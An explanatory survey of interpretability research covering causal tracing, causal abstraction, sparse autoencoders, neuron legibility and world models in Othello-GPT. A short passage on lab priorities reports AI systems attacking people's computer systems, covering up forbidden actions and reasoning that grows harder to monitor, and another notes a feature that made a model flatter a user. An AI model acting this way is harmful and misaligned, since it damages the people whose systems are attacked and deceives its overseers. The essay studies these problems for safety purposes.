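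The best-known application is causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to look for where a language model stores a fact. Chalmers illustrates it with "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The experimenters first give the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answers "Paris". They then run it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, and it no longer gives that answer. Finally, they repeat the corrupted run many times, restoring the original activation at a different place each time, to see which restorations bring "Paris" back. Restoring the last layer at the last word has the largest effect, as expected, because the model's answer comes directly from that layer. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer has the next largest effect.

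This result suggested a way to edit what a model "believes". Researchers adjusted the weights of the middle layer until the model's output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect extended beyond the sentence used for training, as the edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

The edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome does not work in reverse, since the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers also notes that the method seems sensitive to words rather than concepts, because the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. A person who believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could answer in either direction and in any language they spoke. The experimenters seem to have changed something more like a one-way association between phrases than a belief, though the change has surprisingly wide effects.

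In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues compared edits at different layers and found that causal tracing gave no insight into which layer was best to edit. They could change a fact by editing layers other than those where tracing had located it. An edit may work anywhere along the path from question to answer, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

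Causal abstraction tests a whole hypothesis about how a network gets from input to output, whereas patching usually tests one state at a time. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, pairs each of its variables with some part of the network's activations, and checks whether swapping values has the same effect in both. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this as a common language for interpretability, partly to keep researchers from giving plausible explanations that don't reflect how the network works.

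Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a task from psychology. The task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm stores whether the first pair matches in a variable B₁ and whether the second pair matches in B₂, then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

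Take the input *triangle, triangle, square, circle*. B₁ is "match" and B₂ is "mismatch", so the answer is "no". Another input begins *star, moon*, which makes its B₁ "mismatch". If we copy that value into the original run, B₁ and B₂ agree and the answer becomes "yes". We then do the same in the network, by copying whichever part of the activation is supposed to hold B₁. If the network also switches to "yes", it has passed one test. For a perfect match it has to pass them all:

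τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(ᵢ))

N is the network, A is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The map τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The made-up grammar network passes every such test for the algorithm "store the subject's number, then choose the verb" if we pair the stored value with the second coordinate. If we pair it with the first, swapping a plural for a singular doesn't change the verb, so the network fails the test. Causal abstraction can therefore reveal a mistake that the probe did not.

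Trained networks seldom have a separate group of units for each variable. Geiger and co-authors had earlier trained a network on the task with shapes, and could not find any groups of units that matched B₁ and B₂. After rotating the activation space, they found directions that matched. A rotation is a fairly simple transformation, and we would expect to need one if networks spread each variable over many units.

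Real networks also match algorithms imperfectly, which affects whether we can call a state wrong. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different shapes as the same, and so answers wrongly. We would like to say that it has misrepresented those shapes, but a second algorithm with that exception built in would fit the network perfectly, and by that algorithm's rule the network made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may still explain more, for instance if the wider system tends to correct such errors. We may therefore have to prefer an algorithm that fits slightly less well if we want to say that the network misrepresents anything.

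Even a perfect match between a network and an algorithm may not be unique. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can match the same network, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps may link the same network to the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. To show that, the researcher also has to assign each variable its own separate part of the network.

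### When almost any algorithm fits

A more basic objection concerns the map τ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if τ can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The two most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it.

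The rough reason is that if an activation still contains everything about the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, calculate B₁ from it, and put the result in a separate slot. After a swap, the map can convert the slots' new contents into whichever activation makes the network give the required answer. So the map does the calculation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

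The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and says that one of them gave something away, and the model has to name the other. Using a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models whose weights were still random, and somewhat less accurately to small trained models that had never learned the task. On the task with pairs of shapes, the match to networks with random weights was over 80 per cent accurate. Intervening on a network therefore does not remove the problem already known from powerful probes.

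One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The theorem does not apply to these, and they gave more sensible results in the experiments. As a model with 410 million weights learned the task with the two people, the score of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start. But allowing only linear maps makes sense only if there is reason to think that networks encode their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do encode some variables this way. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn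 part of the task.

Another reply is to require that a map work on new material. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In one experiment, a map trained on one set of people's names failed on sentences with other names, so testing it on unfamiliar names would have ruled it out. The new material has to differ enough from the training sentences, though, because the flexible maps did work on new sentences of the same kind.

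Geiger and colleagues treat the claim that a network implements an algorithm as incomplete until someone says which maps are allowed. They would judge that choice by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict. This seems right, and it means that a high score isn't evidence of anything until we know how much freedom the map had. A rotation that still works on unfamiliar words is good evidence about the network. If a flexible map works only on the kind of sentence it was trained on, its score may mostly reflect the map rather than the network.

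### What a positive result licenses

Except for sparse autoencoders, which learn their own list of features, these methods test only for a concept, fact or algorithm that the researcher has chosen in advance. If the researcher is testing for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, these methods support the following conclusions.

| Positive result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
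|---|---|---|
| A linear probe is accurate on new sentences | The activations carry number in a form that is easy to read | Whether the model uses it |
| The probe is also highly selective | The score owes little to memorised words | Whether the model uses it, and whether the control task was a fair comparison |
| Erasing number makes the model choose worse verbs | The model relied on something in the erased directions | Which part it relied on, and whether the erasure removed anything else |
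| A patch changes "is" to "are" | The patched state can determine the verb | Whether it does so when nobody interferes |
| Restoring an activation brings back a lost answer | That activation is enough to recover the answer to this prompt | Whether the model could use the same information under another wording, and where best to edit it |
| Swaps match an algorithm, using a simple map and unfamiliar words | The network works as the algorithm predicts in the cases tested | Whether a different algorithm would fit equally well |

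## Does each concept have its own neuron or direction?

To list everything a network represents, rather than just test for one chosen concept, researchers would need to know where to look. They might examine individual neurons, directions in the network's activation space, or something more complicated.

### One neuron for each concept

The simplest arrangement would be a separate neuron for each concept. Neuroscientists call an imagined brain cell like this a grandmother cell, because it would fire only when a person saw or thought of their grandmother. Some artificial neurons look somewhat like this. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues examined networks that classify scenes, such as airfields and hangars, and found a neuron that was most active over the parts of a picture showing an aeroplane. The network only had to name the scene, so it had presumably learned to detect aeroplanes because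 they help to identify airfields.

Bau and colleagues compared the regions of pictures that activated a neuron with regions labelled "aeroplane", "wheel" and so on, and gave the neuron the label that matched best. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, objects that this method can only find concepts on the list of labels. A person who looks at the pictures can suggest other concepts, but may still be wrong. The network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where the person sees an aeroplane.

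Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, applies versions of the information and use conditions to single neurons and concludes that they often do badly on both. The match between neuron and concept is often weak. For example, Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if the overlap between the region it responded to and the labelled region was just over 4 per cent of their combined area. Ari Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that a neuron's selectivity for one class of picture was a poor guide to how much removing it harmed the network's performance.

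Concepts may also be spread over several layers. Räz cites experiments in which Jason Yosinski and colleagues reused part of a trained network for a new task. The results were worse when they kept only some of a series of middle layers fixed and retrained the rest than when they kept the whole series fixed. This is indirect evidence that those layers jointly computed the same features.

Even so, neurons are not an arbitrary choice of axes, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream. Each neuron applies its own simple function to its total input, so rotating the space of neuron activations would change what the network computes. When Bau and colleagues rotated that space at random, they found detectors for about 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts along the new axes. Neurons evidently line up with concepts much better than random directions do.

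Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A well-known one, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### From neurons to directions

On the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can have its own direction without having its own neuron. In its strong form, the hypothesis implies that any activation h is roughly a sum of features:

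h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature and has length 1, each a measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. A concept with its own neuron is the special case where its direction runs along that neuron's axis.

Early support for the hypothesis came from word vectors. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". Excluding those three words, the word nearest to the result was "queen". The erasure experiments on grammatical number also support the hypothesis, at least for that property.

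A large language model evidently represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts can't all have directions at right angles to one another. A space of ten thousand dimensions, for example, can contain only ten thousand such directions.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the usual explanation of how a network could store more features than it has dimensions. The network gives them directions that overlap slightly, and tolerates some interference between them. The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

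d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of these three directions have an inner product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, the activation is d₁, and its inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If later units replace negative values with zero, they recover the correct values, 1, 0 and 0.

If the first two features are both active, the activation is d₁ + d₂ and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Only the two active features read above the zero threshold, but each reading is half what it would be if that feature were active alone. A unit that reads only the first direction could not distinguish this case from the first feature being present alone at half strength. If all three features are active, their directions cancel and every reading is 0. The plane can therefore represent three features, as long as they seldom occur together.

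Features interfere much less in higher dimensions. Two directions chosen at random in ten thousand dimensions typically have an inner product of only about 0.01, positive or negative. If a hundred features are active at full strength, their overlaps typically shift the reading of any other feature by √(100/10,000) = 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, fewer than one in a million absent features would be misread as present. But if a thousand features are active, the typical error is 0.32, and about 6 per cent of absent features would cross the threshold, giving nearly 60,000 false alarms in a list of a million features. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, a condition known as sparsity.

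Nelson Elhage and co-authors tested this in 2022 on networks small enough to understand completely. They trained each network to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the numbers were usually nonzero, the network stored only the most important ones. When most of them were usually zero, it stored more numbers than it had dimensions, sometimes arranged in the same triangle as above. The experiments show that training can produce superposition. They also suggest that a neuron might be polysemantic because many feature directions overlap with its axis.

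### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores features in superposition, researchers have to recover directions they don't know from activations in which those directions are mixed together. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that attempts this. It first converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then uses them to rebuild the activation:

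f = ReLU(Wh + c)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

ReLU is the rule "replace anything negative by zero". Training adjusts the weights W, the constants c and b, and the directions d to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. The directions have to keep a fixed length, or training could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

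Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which concepts it should find, then interpret each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Unlike a probe, the method can therefore find concepts that researchers did not choose in advance.

The penalty also distorts the strengths and features that the autoencoder learns. If a feature appears alone with a true strength of 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives it a strength of 0.9. The triangle shows a more serious distortion. Describing d₁ + d₂ with the two original features incurs a penalty of 2λ. But d₁ + d₂ also has length 1, so a single new feature pointing in that direction would incur a penalty of only λ. If the pair occurs often enough, training will favour a feature for the combination, even if the network represents the two parts separately. The learned list of features, which researchers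 call a dictionary, may therefore include features that the network does not use as units.

In an early test in 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applied the method to a language model with a single layer. A human rater scored, on a scale up to 14, how well they could explain when each neuron or feature became active. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

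### 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The next year, Adly Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, the largest with 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

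About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. That left about 12 million candidates for interpretation, because nobody can interpret a feature without examples of what activates it. Templeton and colleagues used another Claude model to rate samples of features, since there were too many to read by hand. On average, it rated randomly chosen features as more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons. Most features also had no matching neuron. In a sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had a correlation of 0.3 or less with every neuron in the earlier layers.

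The best-known feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and for photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal strength and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore carried information about the bridge and could affect what the model wrote, but setting it so far above its normal range gives little evidence about its ordinary role.

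The dictionary also had large gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They estimated that they might need a dictionary with about a billion active features to find one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens.

Even a feature with a clear label may not stand for a concept. As Chalmers noted, the "sycophancy" feature may mark only a habit of the model. It responded to flattering remarks, and turning it up made the model lavishly praise a user for inventing the saying "Stop and smell the roses". It also responded to flattery in other people's writing, which is some evidence that it was tracking flattery in general. But to have the concept, the model would have to be able to use it in thoughts about who is flattering whom, or about someone who is not flattering anyone. A list of active features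 does not show how they combine into such thoughts.

### What the dictionaries left out

Researchers can measure what an autoencoder misses by putting its rebuilt activations back into the model and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Published scores had made the damage look smaller. The better a model is, the more training it takes to lower its loss (its prediction error), so a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

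An incomplete dictionary could still be useful. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about twenty features handled familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*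 that they had spent the first half of 2024 improving reconstruction scores and had learned little from it.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in these weights on the same activations from the model Llama 3 8B. In dictionaries of 131,000 features, about 30 per cent of the features were shared. If there were one true list of features and the method found it, the dictionaries should have agreed much more closely.

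David Chanin and colleagues found a subtler failure, called absorption. A feature may seem to respond to every word beginning with S, but fail to respond to "short" because a separate feature for that word represents its first letter too. The penalty for using features encourages this, since using one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Someone who relied on the label "begins with S" would be wrong about an unpredictable set of words. The same failure would be much more serious in a feature labelled "deception".

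### Circles, and the strong feature hypothesis

Some concepts may not fit on a line at all. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle. In idealised form, day number k is at the point

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

so that each day is about 51 degrees on from the one before, and Sunday is next to Monday. "Two days after Saturday" is then a turn of about 103 degrees. The researchers asked the models questions of this kind and changed the activations within the plane of the circle. The answers changed to match, so the models were using the circle to calculate.

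A dictionary could have a correctly labelled feature for each day of the week and still leave out the order of the days, which the calculation requires. Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that the circle lies in a plane, and that features may have more than one dimension. This amendment seems reasonable, but accepting it means dropping the claim that each concept has one direction.

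Smith made a broader objection in a 2024 essay, *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The strong hypothesis is that a network's activity consists entirely of features with clear meanings, so that a complete list of these features and the connections between them would explain everything the network does. Smith points out that finding many meaningful directions does not show this. For example, a model might be consistently cautious because of how thousands of its weights work together, without any feature that stands for caution. Defenders of the strong hypothesis can attribute the failures so far to sparse autoencoders, and better methods may find a better list, but that possibility is no reason to expect the list to be complete.

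### Were the neurons legible all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reopened the question of whether researchers had been right to abandon neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons have one understandable job, and that the best-known evidence for superposition was misread. Cammarata had helped write the 2020 paper that introduced superposition to much of the field.

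The essay reinterprets two famous examples from InceptionV1, one of which is the neuron for cats and cars. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. This is a version of the frog's problem, since "V shape" and "cat face or car front" both fit the famous pictures. Here, at least, an experimenter can separate the two descriptions by showing the network V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

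The other example is a car detector that seemed to spread its signal across several dog neurons in the next layer. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later layers to extract. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. If so, Cammarata and Olah made the same mistake as someone who trusts a probe without checking that the network uses the information.

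InceptionV1 was also unusually hard to read. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames on problems in its design. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser concepts rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars.

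Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to "recursive generalization". During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

The essay also covers modern language models. In many of these, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs x, after passing one of them through a smooth function called SiLU:

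a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The result a can be positive or negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector w by a and adds the product to the residual stream. Cammarata therefore counts the positive and negative "poles" of a neuron separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response can be and still count. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

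Several researchers were unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings, and objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

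There is also earlier evidence that combinations of neurons matter, and a new interpretation of InceptionV1 does not explain it away. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported that the early layers of several language models detect some two-word phrases through a combination of neurons, each of which also responds to many unrelated phrases.

Experiments published since the essay give its claims about neurons more support than the word "hunch" suggests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up that Cammarata co-wrote. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which parts use its output, and found that most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far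 more than any other. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage.

These results are strongest where neurons are easiest to describe. The 95 per cent figure comes from comparisons with random text, which is an easier test than distinguishing passages on closely related subjects. Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss also applies to the 2.9 per cent figure. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but notes that interpretability was meant partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in those situations.

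In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. They used the J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the evangelist, author of the fourth Gospel. It could seem polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

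The John neuron has one function, which seems to be contributing a name. The model uses that name for a saint in one context and for a piece of software in another, so the neuron does not represent a particular person. A neuron can therefore be easy to interpret without representing what we would ordinarily call one concept.

Several neurons may represent the same concept, even if each neuron has only one job. Cammarata's larger networks used many neurons for cars. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons were generally related to the fact. Legible neurons are also compatible with superposition in the residual stream. A large model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons add to it have to overlap.

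Neurons already have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Much as in Google DeepMind's tests, someone who knows what to look for and has good examples of it can usually do better with a probe.

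### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its main aim was no longer to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these work together (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

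One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act as it did.

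The team also wants to study models at levels of abstraction other than small components. For example, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn a whole activation into a passage of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them. Neither change shows that full decomposition is impossible, and both laboratories have kept sparse autoencoders as a tool. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them valuable in June. An incomplete dictionary may well be enough to explain why a model attacked a particular website, if it includes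 the features that mattered. But researchers could not use a dictionary to show that a model has no hidden goal unless they knew that nothing important was missing from it.

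## Do networks represent the world and track what is true?

Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This circle is a small map that matches the order of the days, and the models use it to calculate. Researchers usually call larger structures of this kind "world models", but they disagree about what a structure must do to count as one.

### What counts as a world model

On the minimal definition that Millière and Buckner discuss, a world model is an internal structure that mirrors some domain and on which the system's success depends. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, express the mirroring part as a formula. A network never receives the world itself, w, but only data about it, α(w), such as a camera image. Its early layers, f₁, turn the data into an activation. The activation contains a world model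 if a simple function g can extract from it a simplified description of the world, φ(w):

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For a robot vacuum cleaner, w might be a living room and φ(w) the robot's position on a floor plan. The function g has to be simple, for example linear, because a complicated one might compute the position itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do not count the world model as learned if an equally simple function could extract φ(w) directly from the data. They also do not infer a world model from good performance. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in a table, and they see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

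A stricter definition requires global coherence, meaning that the model represents a situation the same way however it came about and follows the rules of the domain everywhere. Cognitive scientists often also require that the system can use its model to simulate events that have not happened, as a chess player does when trying out a move in their head.

### A board decoded from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, if A4 is empty, B4 and C4 hold white discs, and D4 holds a black one, Black can play A4 and turn B4 and C4 black. Because one move can change many squares, working out the position from a list of moves takes some work.

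Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on such lists, taken from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, with no indication that A4 is next to B4, and the network learned only to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

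Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7 per cent at the best layer. A flexible probe can learn to compute the answer itself, so the researchers also tried these probes on a network with random weights, where the error stayed above 25 per cent. Training had evidently made the board much easier to extract.

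To test whether the network used its internal board, the researchers altered it. They adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe classified one chosen square differently. They repeated this at each later layer because those layers partly undid the change. In the example, if D4 becomes white and no other black disc completes a trap, A4 is no longer legal and the network should stop predicting it. In 1,000 test positions, the researchers compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The method worked at least as well on another 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, so the network was not just recalling positions from its training.

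The linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong concept. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

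colour = m × t

The disc's colour is the product of m and t. No weighted sum of m and t equals that product, so a linear probe cannot extract the colour from a network that stores only m and t. Using the new directions, Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors per position. Erasing a disc in the same way left an average of 0.02.

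Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the minimal sense. A simple function extracts the board from the network's internal states, and the network's success at predicting legal moves depends on that representation. Most of this model also counts as learned, because a linear function of the moves can't determine who owns each occupied square. It can determine only which squares are occupied, since discs never leave the board.

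### Many narrow rules

Othello-GPT seems to work out the board using many narrow rules, rather than by replaying the game and turning over the trapped discs after each move, as a person could. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, known from earlier work, that fires when a player has just taken A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the network's representation of the board towards that player owning B4, C4 and D4. This is correct if the move trapped B4 and C4. It is wrong if Black has just taken A4 and every other disc in the line is white, because the move must then have been legal due to some other line. B4, C4 and D4 are still white, so other parts of the network have to counteract the rule.

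Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the game. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer, the tree accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity. They then switched off the neurons that responded to one particular pattern of discs that makes a square legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to below 1 per cent of its former value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons thus do what their rules describe, but the network must have other ways of reaching the same predictions, since the probability did not fall that far in most positions with the pattern.

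Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. From about halfway through a game, the network sometimes computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. However, altering the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, so the network was still using it.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests the separate question of whether all these rules amount to a coherent model. Checking only whether each move is legal is not enough. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that is not full. A program that chose at random and kept track of nothing would make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. They checked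 whether the model accepted the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board, and whether it could tell apart openings that lead to different boards.

Millière and Buckner cite these tests as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks a coherent model, but only one of its two versions failed them. The version trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues studied, scored 0.98 out of 1 for treating equivalent openings alike, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the experimenters replaced a tenth of the moves with other legal ones, 97 per cent of the random-game version's games stayed legal, compared with only 5 per cent for the championship version. Yet non-linear probes could extract the board from the championship version as well, with errors on about 9 per cent of squares, so a decodable board does not guarantee coherence. The success of the random-game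 version also shows that narrow rules can produce nearly coherent play if they correct one another well enough. That version learned from far more games, and more varied ones, so it is hard to tell whether the number or the variety made the difference.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that even the better version gives illegal moves a total probability that rises to about 7 per cent near the end of a game. Linear probes on its activations could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move broke. Cao and colleagues left interventions for future work, so it is not yet known whether the network uses this information.

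Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT simulates possible future moves. Doing so would have done little to help the version trained on random games predict the next move, because the next move in a random game does not depend on what would happen later.

### Can text alone connect a model to the world?

Language models can also perform well without being coherent. When Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4, then a leading model, it solved all their puzzles about how three people were seated. But when they gave it two differently worded sets of clues that left the same seatings possible, it scored only 0.21 for accepting the same further statements after both. A more basic objection is that a model trained only on text cannot represent the world at all, however coherent it is.

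Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this objection in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It can reply to a message about coconuts, but it doesn't connect the signal "coconut" to actual coconuts. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

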